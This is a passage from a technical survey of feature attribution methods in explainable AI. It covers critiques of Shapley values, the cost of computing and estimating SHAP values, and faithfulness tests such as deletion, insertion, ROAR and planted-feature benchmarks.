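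Huang and Marques-Silva show why Shapley values and relevance can differ. Once a coalition is sufficient, adding another feature can't change the average output. The non-zero contributions to a feature's Shapley value therefore come only from coalitions that are not sufficient, while its relevance depends only on those that are. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) considers how to combine minimal sufficient sets into scores for individual features. It rules out the Shapley value because computing it requires other sets as well.

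One objection to the critics' argument is that the positive sign already shows that being armed counts against silence. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that this feature plays no part in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it. Their reply holds only when starting from the current input. If one sensor were on, disarming the alarm would silence it, and the Shapley value accounts for such cases.

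Another objection is that a different definition of a good explanation, or a different value function, might remove the conflict. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) points out that looking only for the smallest sufficient sets, instead of all minimal ones, can't make an irrelevant feature relevant. It also reports initial experiments in which single baselines caused even more problems than averages. The alarm example is consistent with this. If the baseline is a disarmed alarm with all three sensors on, the irrelevant feature, being armed, gets 1/4 and each sensor gets −1/12, so the irrelevant feature leads by a wider margin.

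People's preferences about explanations don't clearly count for or against Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues cite the philosopher Peter Lipton's example of beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, Lipton holds that temperature is the better explanation, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. Kumar and colleagues see a conflict with Shapley values, which divide the credit among the temperature and both mutations. But with a baseline in which all three are absent, temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, so the ranking agrees with Lipton. A reader still can't tell from these values that removing just one mutation would change nothing.

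Logical relevance has a weakness too, because a sufficient set must guarantee the output for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. A single unrealistic input can therefore make a set insufficient and change which features count as relevant. Relevance is also a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't distinguish a feature that matters constantly from one that rarely matters.

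### Changing the value function

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values in explanations "fundamentally flawed". *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) takes a narrower position, attributing the problems solely to the value function and arguing that the Shapley value itself is sound. Létoffé and colleagues describe a replacement based on sufficiency, which they call corrected SHAP scores.

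In its simplest form, v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they aren't. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it is a null player and must score zero. The table compares the two value functions on the alarm, the two-feature model and a third example from Huang and Marques-Silva. In that example, the model outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0, and the input being explained has all three features equal to 1.

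| Example | Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value, average output | Shapley value, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | armed | no | 0.17 | 0 |
| Alarm | each sensor | yes | −0.12 | 1/3 |
| Two features | x₁ | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Two features | x₂ | no | 0.25 | 0 |
| Three features | x₁ | yes | 0 | 1/6 |
| Three features | x₂ | yes | 0.375 | 2/3 |
| Three features | x₃ | yes | 0.125 | 1/6 |

The new scores are consistent with feature relevance in every row, but they show neither how much a feature moved the output nor in which direction, because they always add up to 1 and are never negative. When the output is a number instead of a class, the analyst also has to choose how large a change counts as a different prediction. A bank that wants to account for an $8,000 difference between two loan predictions would still need the original kind of Shapley value.

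Corrected scores can also be hard to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva considered a class of logic circuits for which exact Shapley values of the average output are easy to compute. If a corrected score is zero only for irrelevant features, computing the scores also reveals which features are relevant. Determining whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for these circuits, so no efficient method can compute such scores for all of them unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

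## Computing Shapley values and what it costs

Ordinary Shapley values are also hard to compute for most models, because the formula uses the scores of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n features. If a model takes a millisecond per run, the computation takes about 12 days for 30 features and about 35 years for 40.

Leaving out even one coalition can change the Shapley values. In "not very good", raising the score of "very good" by 1 lowers the Shapley value of "not" by 1/3 and raises the values of the other two words by 1/6 each. An analyst who can only submit inputs and read scores can't know that coalition's score without running the model on it. To avoid running every coalition, one can either use knowledge of how the model is built or accept an estimate.

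### Models with fast exact values

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. Given the SHAP values for an input, the average output is easy to compute, since by the efficiency property it equals the model's output for that input minus the sum of the SHAP values.

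The other direction uses random masks that keep each feature with probability q, much as RISE does. The average over such masks mixes coalitions of different sizes in proportions that depend on q, so averages at several values of q reveal the total for each size. For "good", the average marginal contribution is

a(1 − q)² + bq(1 − q) + cq²,

where a, b and c are its total contributions to coalitions of zero, one and two other words. This average was 2 for q close to 0, 1.25 at one half and 0 for q close to 1, so a = 2, b = 3 and c = 0. The Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 then give 2/3 + 3/6 + 0 = 7/6, the exact value. The number of averages needed grows only in proportion to n, so the method is fast whenever the averages are.

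Shapley values are fast to compute for linear regression, decision trees, and sums of trees such as random forests. Every input to a decision tree ends at exactly one leaf, so the average output is the sum of the leaves' values, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that leaf. But for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activations, computing Shapley values is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, for which nobody knows a fast method.

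The result for logistic regression depends on the output scale. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider SHAP values for the model's predicted probability. The model's log-odds are a linear function of the features, so SHAP values for the log-odds are as easy to compute as those for linear regression.

Dependent features make the conditional version hard to compute even for trivial models. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that outputs one of its features unchanged. If the analyst takes the conditional averages directly from a dataset, computing this model's SHAP values is #P-hard, even though a single pass over the data gives its average output. The interventional version avoids this difficulty for trees because it averages single-baseline values, which are each fast to compute.

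*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a direct algorithm for computing SHAP values for a class of logic circuits that includes binary decision trees. It also shows that even approximating SHAP values is hard for some models, such as formulas that join several AND conditions with OR. A fast method can estimate how many inputs satisfy such a formula, to within any chosen percentage. Under widely believed assumptions, no fast method can do the same for its SHAP values, or reliably tell which of two features has the higher SHAP value.

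These proofs concern errors measured as a percentage of the true value, so they don't rule out useful estimates. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, sampling can get within 0.01 of a Shapley value in a moderate number of runs. But if the true value is 0.0001, that estimate may have the wrong sign.

TreeSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues developed for tree models, is the main exception in practice to the need for estimates. Trees allow a shortcut because each leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it, so all other features are null players for that leaf. A model with 100 trees of depth four has at most 1,600 leaves. Each leaf involves at most four features, and therefore at most 16 coalitions, however many columns the table has.

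Van den Broeck and colleagues found that the original TreeSHAP algorithm doesn't compute conditional SHAP values exactly, although its developers had claimed it did. They also proved that no fast algorithm can compute these values exactly for all trees unless #P-hard problems have fast solutions, because any dataset can be rewritten as a tree of similar size. TreeSHAP still computes exact Shapley values, but for its own way of filling in hidden features.

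### Sampling orders

For other models, the simplest estimate averages each feature's marginal contributions over a random sample of the n! orders. The estimates still add up to the right total.

In the six orders of "not very good", the word "not" contributes −1, −1, −1, −4, −5 and −5. These numbers have a standard deviation of about 1.86. The average over 100 random orders estimates the true value of −2.83 with a standard error of 1.86/√100, or about 0.19. Halving this error takes four times as many orders.

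Each order takes about one run per feature, so with 1,000 features, 100 orders take about 100,000 runs. If each coalition's score is an average over 100 baseline cases, the total rises to about 10 million runs.

Following each order with its reverse improves the estimate without requiring more runs. For "not", the three possible pairs have averages of −3, −3 and −2.5, with a standard deviation of only about 0.24. Fifty pairs, which use the same number of runs as 100 separate orders, give a standard error of about 0.03. If "not" joins before "good" in one order, it joins after "good" in the other, so any interaction between two features affects "not" equally in every pair. Only interactions among three or more features still add noise.

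### From LIME to KernelSHAP

Sampling orders uses each run for at most two features, the one that has just joined and the one about to join. Regression can use it for all of them. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, does so by fitting a linear surrogate to its masked runs,

g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the features in S.

LIME chooses the coefficients of its linear model g to minimize the weighted squared difference between g and the original model's outputs, plus a penalty for g's complexity. Masks that leave the input closer to the original get more weight. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* points out that LIME's developers chose the weights and penalty by rule of thumb, and that with those choices the coefficients are not Shapley values.

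The same paper shows which choices do give Shapley values. There must be no penalty, and each coalition must have the weight

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. This is the Shapley kernel, and KernelSHAP is the method based on it. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the surrogate must match their scores exactly. Economists had published an equivalent formulation in 1988, which Lundberg and Lee discovered while preparing their paper.

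With three words, every coalition of one or two words has a weight of 1/3. Matching the empty phrase sets φ₀ to 0, and matching the full phrase makes the three coefficients sum to −1. Each one-word coalition then pulls that word's coefficient towards the word's score on its own. Each two-word coalition pulls the missing word's coefficient towards its leave-one-out effect, because the sum is fixed.

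| Word | Score alone | Leave-one-out | Midpoint | Midpoint + 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −1 | −5 | −3 | −17/6 |
| "very" | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| "good" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7/6 |

Without the fixed total, the best coefficients would be the midpoints, but these sum to −1.5. The least-squares solution spreads the missing 0.5 equally, which gives the exact Shapley values. Weighting all eight coalitions equally, with no fixed total, would produce the Banzhaf values instead.

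The surrogate's coefficients can be right even if its predictions are poor. In this example, it gives "very good" a score of 11/6, or about 1.8, while the model gives it 4.

The full regression still needs all 2ⁿ scores, so KernelSHAP runs it on a sample of coalitions. If the value function is linear, any sample with enough different coalitions gives the exact answer. Otherwise, the error depends on how far the scores are from the best linear fit.

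In 2017, Lundberg and Lee compared KernelSHAP with LIME and an earlier Shapley sampling method. They explained one input for each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100, and repeated every estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP was more accurate than the sampling method for the same number of model runs, especially with a penalty that favours few features. LIME's values could differ significantly from the SHAP values. However, the test followed only one feature in each tree, and the penalty suits models like the second tree, which ignores 97 of its features. Later tests on more datasets found that KernelSHAP had a smaller advantage over sampling feature orders.

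### Better samples

KernelSHAP usually samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. With 100 features, about 20% of the sampled coalitions contain either 1 or 99 features. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) samples coalitions by their leverage scores instead. A leverage score measures how much a single data point can influence a fitted regression, and sampling points in proportion to their leverage gives a nearly optimal fit from few points.

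Computing leverage scores normally requires going through all the points, which is impossible with 2ⁿ coalitions. Musco and Witter proved that here the score of a coalition S is 1/C(n, |S|). Their method, Leverage SHAP, can therefore pick a size from 1 to n − 1 uniformly at random, and then a random coalition of that size. With 100 features, only about 2% of the sampled coalitions now have 1 or 99 features. The method never draws the same coalition twice. It also runs the model on the complement of each coalition it draws, which has a similar effect to reversing an order.

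The number of runs needed is on the order of

n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and ε sets the precision. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates then satisfy

sum of squared errors ≤ ε × γ × sum of squared Shapley values.

The factor γ measures how badly a linear surrogate fits the coalition scores. It is zero for a linear value function and about 0.56 for the phrase "not very good". The bound covers all the features together, so it doesn't guarantee that a small Shapley value has the right sign. It also leaves out a constant factor, so an analyst can't use it to work out exactly how many runs to make. Tyler Chen and colleagues later provided guarantees for KernelSHAP too.

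Musco and Witter tested the methods on eight datasets, using tree models so that they could compute the exact values with TreeSHAP. On a dataset about crime in US communities, with ten runs per feature, the errors of basic KernelSHAP were about 34% of the size of the scores. The SHAP software's optimized version, which already uses complements and avoids repeats, reduced this to 15%, and Leverage SHAP reduced it to 12%, so most of the gain came from those two optimizations. Across all eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the optimized version.

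*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) uses Leverage SHAP to measure how much each claim in a language model's written reasoning affects its forecast.

### Correcting an approximation

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use the speed of tree models to explain other models. They first fit an approximation f, such as a set of boosted trees, to the scores of the sampled coalitions. By additivity,

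φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(v − f).

They compute the first term exactly and estimate the second from the sample. The second term depends only on f's errors, so a good approximation leaves little to estimate. A poor one adds noise but doesn't bias the result, as long as the runs used to fit f are separate from those used to correct it. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts. For each part, they fit an approximation to the other nine and use that part to correct it, then they average the ten results.

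These are the average errors measured on eight datasets with 40 runs per feature. The last column is the square root of the middle one and gives the size of the errors relative to the size of the scores.

| Method | Relative squared error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling orders | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Correction with boosted trees | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

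The new method's squared error is 11 times lower than that of sampling orders, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. The squared error from sampling orders is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so that method would need about 11 times as many runs to match the new one. The gap looks smaller in the last column, where even the worst method is within 4%.

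The benefit also varies between datasets. On health-survey data, the correction reduced Leverage SHAP's squared error by a factor of about 280, but the model was a random forest, which boosted trees can approximate closely. On one dataset with independent features, the factor was 1.1. With few runs, the trees have too little training data, and the method does worse than KernelSHAP.

Liu and colleagues show that all these estimators share one formula for the main part of their mean squared error:

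variance of [c(S) × (v(S) − h(S))] / m.

Here m is the number of runs, c(S) is the coalition's weight in the Shapley formula divided by its probability of being drawn, and h is an approximation to the value function. In Witter and colleagues' method, h is the fitted f. In KernelSHAP, h is implicitly the best linear fit. A better approximation, or more samples where the approximation is poor, can therefore improve an estimator.

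Their own estimator, EASE, does both. It uses 20% of its runs as a pilot sample to estimate which coalition sizes have the largest remaining errors, then samples those sizes more often. They tested it on six real tasks with up to 200 runs per feature, and a version with a nearly linear approximation had the lowest error for most of that range. The gains were clearest for a vision transformer explained through 16 image patches and for two tasks that involved valuing training data from the 50 US states. They were small for three random forests, probably because a linear approximation already captured most of the variation in the scores. In the three tasks where Liu and colleagues broke down the running time, model runs took up most of the time, so counting runs is a fair way to compare these methods.

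### Predicting the values in one pass

All of these estimators start again for each new input. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train a second neural network that takes an input and returns estimates of all its Shapley values at once. Training it on exact values would be too expensive, so they use KernelSHAP's regression. At each step they draw an input and a coalition S, and adjust the network to reduce

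[v(S) − v(empty) − the sum of the predicted φᵢ over the features in S]².

FastSHAP draws coalitions according to the Shapley kernel. A sufficiently flexible network with enough data would then learn the exact Shapley values, provided its predictions add up to the right total. FastSHAP ensures this by spreading any gap equally over the features, as the regression for "not very good" did when it added 1/6 to each word.

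On three datasets (news articles, census records and company bankruptcies), the other estimators needed 200 to 2,000 model runs per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy, with KernelSHAP needing 1,200 to 2,000. These figures date from 2021, and the newer estimators would probably need fewer runs.

The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to train FastSHAP. Jethani and colleagues used 32 to 64 coalitions for each training input. With 10,000 inputs, one pass through the data takes at least 320,000 runs, enough for 160 KernelSHAP explanations at 2,000 runs each, and training normally takes many passes. FastSHAP is therefore better suited to a service that explains every prediction than to an auditor with a few cases to examine. With KernelSHAP, the auditor can also keep adding runs until an estimate settles, whereas FastSHAP's error stays the same unless someone improves the network.

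### What more runs can't fix

More runs bring an estimate closer to the Shapley value of the chosen value function, but that value depends on the choice. In the example with two identical features, the feature the model ignores gets exactly 1/4 in the conditional version and exactly 0 in the interventional version, so more sampling would not bring the two results together. By comparison, the gap between the best and worst methods in Witter and colleagues' test was less than 3% of the size of the scores.

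Estimating the value function can also add sampling error. If v(S) is an average over random baseline cases, using too few makes every score noisy, and drawing more reduces the noise. But if the conditional version uses a poor estimate of the conditional distributions, extra runs make the scores more precise but still base them on the wrong distribution.

A simple check for sampling error is to repeat the calculation with new random coalitions and compare the scores. Large differences mean the sample is too small. Close agreement means the sampling error is small, but it does not show that the baseline is suitable, because both calculations use the same one.

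## Tests that remove features or plant the answer

SHAP or RISE scores can be the same on every run and still poorly reflect what the model does. Faithfulness, the match between an explanation and the model's behaviour, is hard to measure because nobody knows in advance what a trained network relies on. Researchers have tried removing the features that an explanation ranks highest to check whether the output falls, and building datasets or models in which they already know which features matter.

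### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues published two removal tests together with RISE. Both start from a ranking of the pixels. The deletion test works as follows.

1. Run the model on the full image and record the probability of the class.
2. Set the next few highest-ranked pixels to zero, run the model again and record the new probability.
3. Repeat until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

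A good ranking puts the evidence first, so the curve falls quickly as pixels are removed and the area under it is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

Suppose a photograph of a dog has four equal regions: the face, the body, a ball and some grass. One map ranks them in that order and another ranks them in reverse. These are invented probabilities of "dog" for the deletion test.

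| Regions removed | Face first | Grass first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each step adds a strip that is 1/4 wide and as high as the average of its two ends. The areas are about 0.24 for the face-first map and 0.69 for the grass-first map, so the face-first map scores better.

The last column, read from the bottom up, is also an insertion curve for the face-first map, because it gives the probabilities as the face, body, ball and grass return. If both tests used the same baseline, a map's insertion score would always equal the reversed map's deletion score. Petsiuk and colleagues chose different baselines. They start insertion from a blurred image because pixels restored to a blank canvas can form a misleading shape, such as an oval that looks like a balloon, and blurring makes this less likely. Blurring doesn't suit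 deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

The tests don't use the sizes of the scores, so they can't check whether SHAP has divided an output correctly. They also follow only one path through the coalitions, which covers 5 of the 16 in this example, and Li and colleagues proved that Shapley values don't determine the best path. Redundant features cause the same problem as in leave-one-out. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that if either of two features is enough for the output, whichever one the test removes first looks useless.

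For text, the usual counterparts are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which annotators marked the passages that support each label. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, define the two measures in terms of the probability f of the model's original answer and the set E of words that the explanation selects:

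comprehensiveness = f(all words) − f(all words except E)

sufficiency = f(all words) − f(only the words in E).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected words should lower the model's confidence, and low sufficiency, because those words alone should nearly preserve it. If the four regions were words and an explanation selected only "face", its comprehensiveness would be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and its sufficiency 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with the selected words alone than with the full text. Hase and colleagues average each measure over selections of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

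### RISE's scores in 2018

Petsiuk and colleagues ran both tests on the ImageNet validation images. They compared RISE with LIME, with a sliding grey square, and with Grad-CAM, which combines a network's internal activations with gradients.

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
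| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding square | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.1158 | 0.5917 |

RISE had the best score in every column, but its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG16 was only 0.0034, and its score there had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. RISE also used four to eight times as many masked images as LIME, which may explain some of its lead. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since newer methods such as TRACE have beaten RISE on similar tests.

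The same paper reports results for the pointing game, an older test that compares a map with human labels. A map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside the box that a person drew around the object. On VGG16, RISE scored highest, with 87.33% on the PASCAL VOC photographs and 50.71% on MSCOCO, compared with 80.00% and 49.60% for the next best method. On ResNet50, RISE scored 88.94% and 55.58%, below CAM's 90.60% and 58.4%. CAM is a forerunner of Grad-CAM that works only with certain network designs, and the VGG16 results don't include it.

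Petsiuk and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this test. If a classifier recognizes a car partly by the road, a faithful map should highlight the road, and the pointing game would count that as a miss. A high score shows that a map picks out the labelled object, which is useful for locating objects but is weak evidence of what the classifier used.

### When the test resembles the method

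RISE builds its map by setting pixels to zero, and the deletion test scores the map by doing the same. If a classifier reacts oddly to zeroed pixels, that reaction affects both the map and its score. This gives RISE an advantage over Grad-CAM, which never runs the model on a masked image.

The insertion results partly address this objection, because that test uses a blur instead of zeros and RISE's lead over LIME was larger there than in deletion. But insertion still scores a map by the model's output on partly hidden images, which is close to what RISE averages.

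Hase and colleagues tested how well a method can score by optimizing the test measure directly. Their random search tries random sets of words and keeps whichever set scores best on that measure. They gave each method a similar number of passes through the model, typically 1,000, and compared the methods on five text datasets with two versions of a BERT classifier. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of the 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 percentage points. LIME did better on comprehensiveness in 7 of the 10.

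They don't regard this as cheating, because if an explanation is supposed to be a small set of words that preserves the answer, it makes sense to search for one. Their improved local search did better still. But the result means that a method can lose on sufficiency simply because it measures something else. LIME and SHAP score every word, and the highest-scoring words may not form the best small set.

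### Retraining after removal

The output may also fall because the masked input is unlike the model's training data, regardless of what information the mask removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet50 trained on normal pictures classified 76.68% of normal pictures correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. A new network trained on altered pictures classified 63.53% of them correctly, which shows that most of the information needed for the task was still there, though the original network couldn't use it.

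Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), therefore trains a new network from scratch after removing pixels. It ranks the pixels of every training and test image and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They repeated the training five times for each setting. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

On three image collections, three gradient methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking. Only variants that combine many noisy gradient maps by squaring them or taking their variance beat the random ranking by a wide margin. The experiment didn't include SHAP or RISE. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later applied ROAR to DeepSHAP, which uses a neural network's internals to approximate SHAP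 values quickly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

DeepSHAP's poor result may partly reflect the texture of its map. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph in a standard collection, neither of which uses the model. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the photographs were missing scattered random pixels, but only 28% accurate when the missing half was a single random rectangle. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, while a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

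Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring uses neither the image nor the model, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved ROAR scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that thickens the bright areas improved them in 74. The comparisons covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates. Some of the differences were small. ROAD, a later variant of the test, gave similar results.

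Results in the 2021 paper suggest the same effect. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method brought its ROAR results level with those of two methods whose maps were already smooth. DeepSHAP's maps are speckled pixel by pixel, so they start at a disadvantage. RISE's maps are smooth, so a good ROAR score for RISE would need to be compared with the scores of equally smooth maps that ignore the model.

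A deeper limitation of ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues check ROAR on synthetic data with 16 features, which all share one strong source of noise, but only four also contain the signal that determines the label. They fit a linear model and remove the other 12 features first, following the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, as in the older test, accuracy falls quickly, which they treat as an error of that test. With retraining, accuracy holds until they start removing the informative features.

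But a least-squares model gives weight to those 12 features, because it can use them to subtract the noise from the other four. The fall in the original model's accuracy without retraining reflects its real dependence on them. ROAR tests whether the data would let a new model predict well without these features.

Redundant features create the opposite problem. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that uses only one of two equally informative features. If an explanation correctly names that feature and ROAR removes it, the retrained model can use the other, so accuracy doesn't fall and the correct explanation looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest looking for a sudden fall in accuracy once all the redundant features are removed. ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so a loan applicant can't use it to check whether a single explanation is right.

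### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues test the original model but change how they train it. If hiding words lowers the output of a given trained model, then hiding them caused the fall, so they reject the usual complaint that nobody can tell why the output fell. They worry instead that the model's output on masked text may depend on chance factors such as its random starting weights, since its training data contained no such text.

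In their example, someone trains a classifier on single words and explains it by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The symbol wasn't in the task's training data, so the model's output for it is close to arbitrary. Every explanation then compares the model's output for a word with this nearly arbitrary output.

Their remedy adds a masked copy of each example to the training data, with the same label. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points.

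The new models scored worse on the removal tests. The comprehensiveness of random search fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the sufficiency of random search worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. Hase and colleagues explain that a model's confidence is easier to push close to 0 or 1 with inputs the model has never learned to handle. High scores on ordinary models may therefore partly measure how erratic those models are.

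This approach tests a single explanation more fairly than ROAR does, but only someone who can train the model can use it. An auditor who receives a finished model can't, because a retrained version might rely on different words. Hase and colleagues also don't guarantee that the approach removes all influence of the starting weights.

### Planting the answer

Zhou and colleagues designed a test in which they knew which features a model needed. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds themselves did not predict the label. They then altered only the pictures with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring an area or shifting the hue of an area. A model with high accuracy must be using the alteration.

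The random labels matter because a model could otherwise predict the label without using the planted feature. Zhou and colleagues checked an earlier test, in which the background of each picture matched the label perfectly, and found that a model could reach high accuracy from the animal alone. The supposed right answer was that the model used the background, but it could have used the animal instead.

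They trained 100 networks, of which 70% reached an accuracy above 95%. For networks this accurate, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the area that the alteration could affect. SHAP did best of five methods, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution there. The area covered 40% of the image, so SHAP's scores were about three times as dense inside it as outside. That is well above chance, but nearly a third of the attribution went to pixels that a near-perfect model would not need.

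Results also varied with the kind of alteration. SHAP tracked watermarks best, but it gave them more credit as they became more visible, and people need explanations most for artifacts they can't easily see. All the methods tended to detect a watermark's presence better than its absence, although both were equally informative about the label. Zhou and colleagues note that a masking method such as LIME can hide a watermark but can't easily add one.

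These results are more encouraging for SHAP than those of Bilodeau and colleagues, but the tests differed. Bilodeau and colleagues tested small changes to one feature, whereas a planted watermark covers a region and is either present or absent.

Even a perfect classifier may use only some of the features researchers plant. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on pictures in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. They therefore built networks by setting every weight by hand. One of these counts the pixels of each of several colours and outputs the most common colour. Every coloured pixel matters equally, and pixels of the other colours count against the chosen colour.

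They scored each attribution map by how much of it fell on relevant pixels and how many of those pixels it covered. They combined the two measures into a score from 0 to 1 and set the pass mark at 0.5.

- DeepSHAP passed at locating the relevant pixels but failed at telling positive from negative. It gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour.
- LIME passed or failed depending on the software that divided the image into patches.
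- Occlusion passed only when the covering patch had the exact background colour, a dark grey with a value of 20 out of 255. It failed with black.

Any method that sets hidden pixels to a default value, as RISE does, could fail in the way black did here. For this network, the background colour is known to be the right baseline because it has no effect on the count, but a real photograph has no such colour.

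Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check how well insertion and deletion rank attribution methods, comparing each test's ranking with the one based on the known answer. They added channels that respond to unfamiliar colours and randomly disturb the count, to imitate how a trained network becomes unreliable on strange inputs.

| Removal test | Rank correlation, with confusion | Rank correlation, without |
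|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the test ranked the methods correctly. With the confusion, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the correct one, and even without it neither test's correlation was close to 1. This is the most direct evidence against relying on rankings like the one RISE led in 2018. The size of the effect in real networks is uncertain because the researchers chose how the artificial confusion works.

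A method that can't find the planted answer in a simple network deserves little trust in a complicated one. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a method that finds a watermark may still miss a subtler cue. Zhou and colleagues suggest that before explaining the real model, developers train one that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it.

### Removal tests on language models

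Some newer tests for language models remove words at random instead of by rank. They keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and measure how much the model's next-word predictions change. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method looks better on these tests if it gives every word a high score, because more of the text is kept and the predictions change less.

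On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most gradient methods kept about 20. The random scores preserved the model's predictions better than six of the seven real methods did.

Huang and Chan's correction raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, for example, keep 37% of the words on average. Taking their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, raises that share to 53% without changing the order of the scores. The test repeats this for shares from 5% to 95% and takes the area under the resulting curve.

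After the correction, random scores were on average the worst at preserving predictions for both the Llama and the Mistral model. In the reverse test, which removes high-scoring words, random scores still beat three of eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept, or in the reverse test removed, more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't say whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more context.

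*From Plausible to Actionable* by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argues that removal tests are unreliable for language models in general. The paper is about explanations that models write of their own outputs, but its objections also apply to attribution scores. A model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training, or keep predicting a sentiment after every emotional word is removed. It may also refuse to answer because the remaining text looks unnatural. Small changes, such as a missing comma, can alter the answer too.

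If a model answers from memory, its output stays the same whichever words the test removes. This correctly shows that the model didn't need those words, but the test can't then distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. A refusal is worse, because it lowers the probability of the original answer and so counts as evidence that the removed words were important. Comparing each result with the result of removing the same number of random words would expose some of these false drops, but not those where only a particular gap in the text triggers the refusal.

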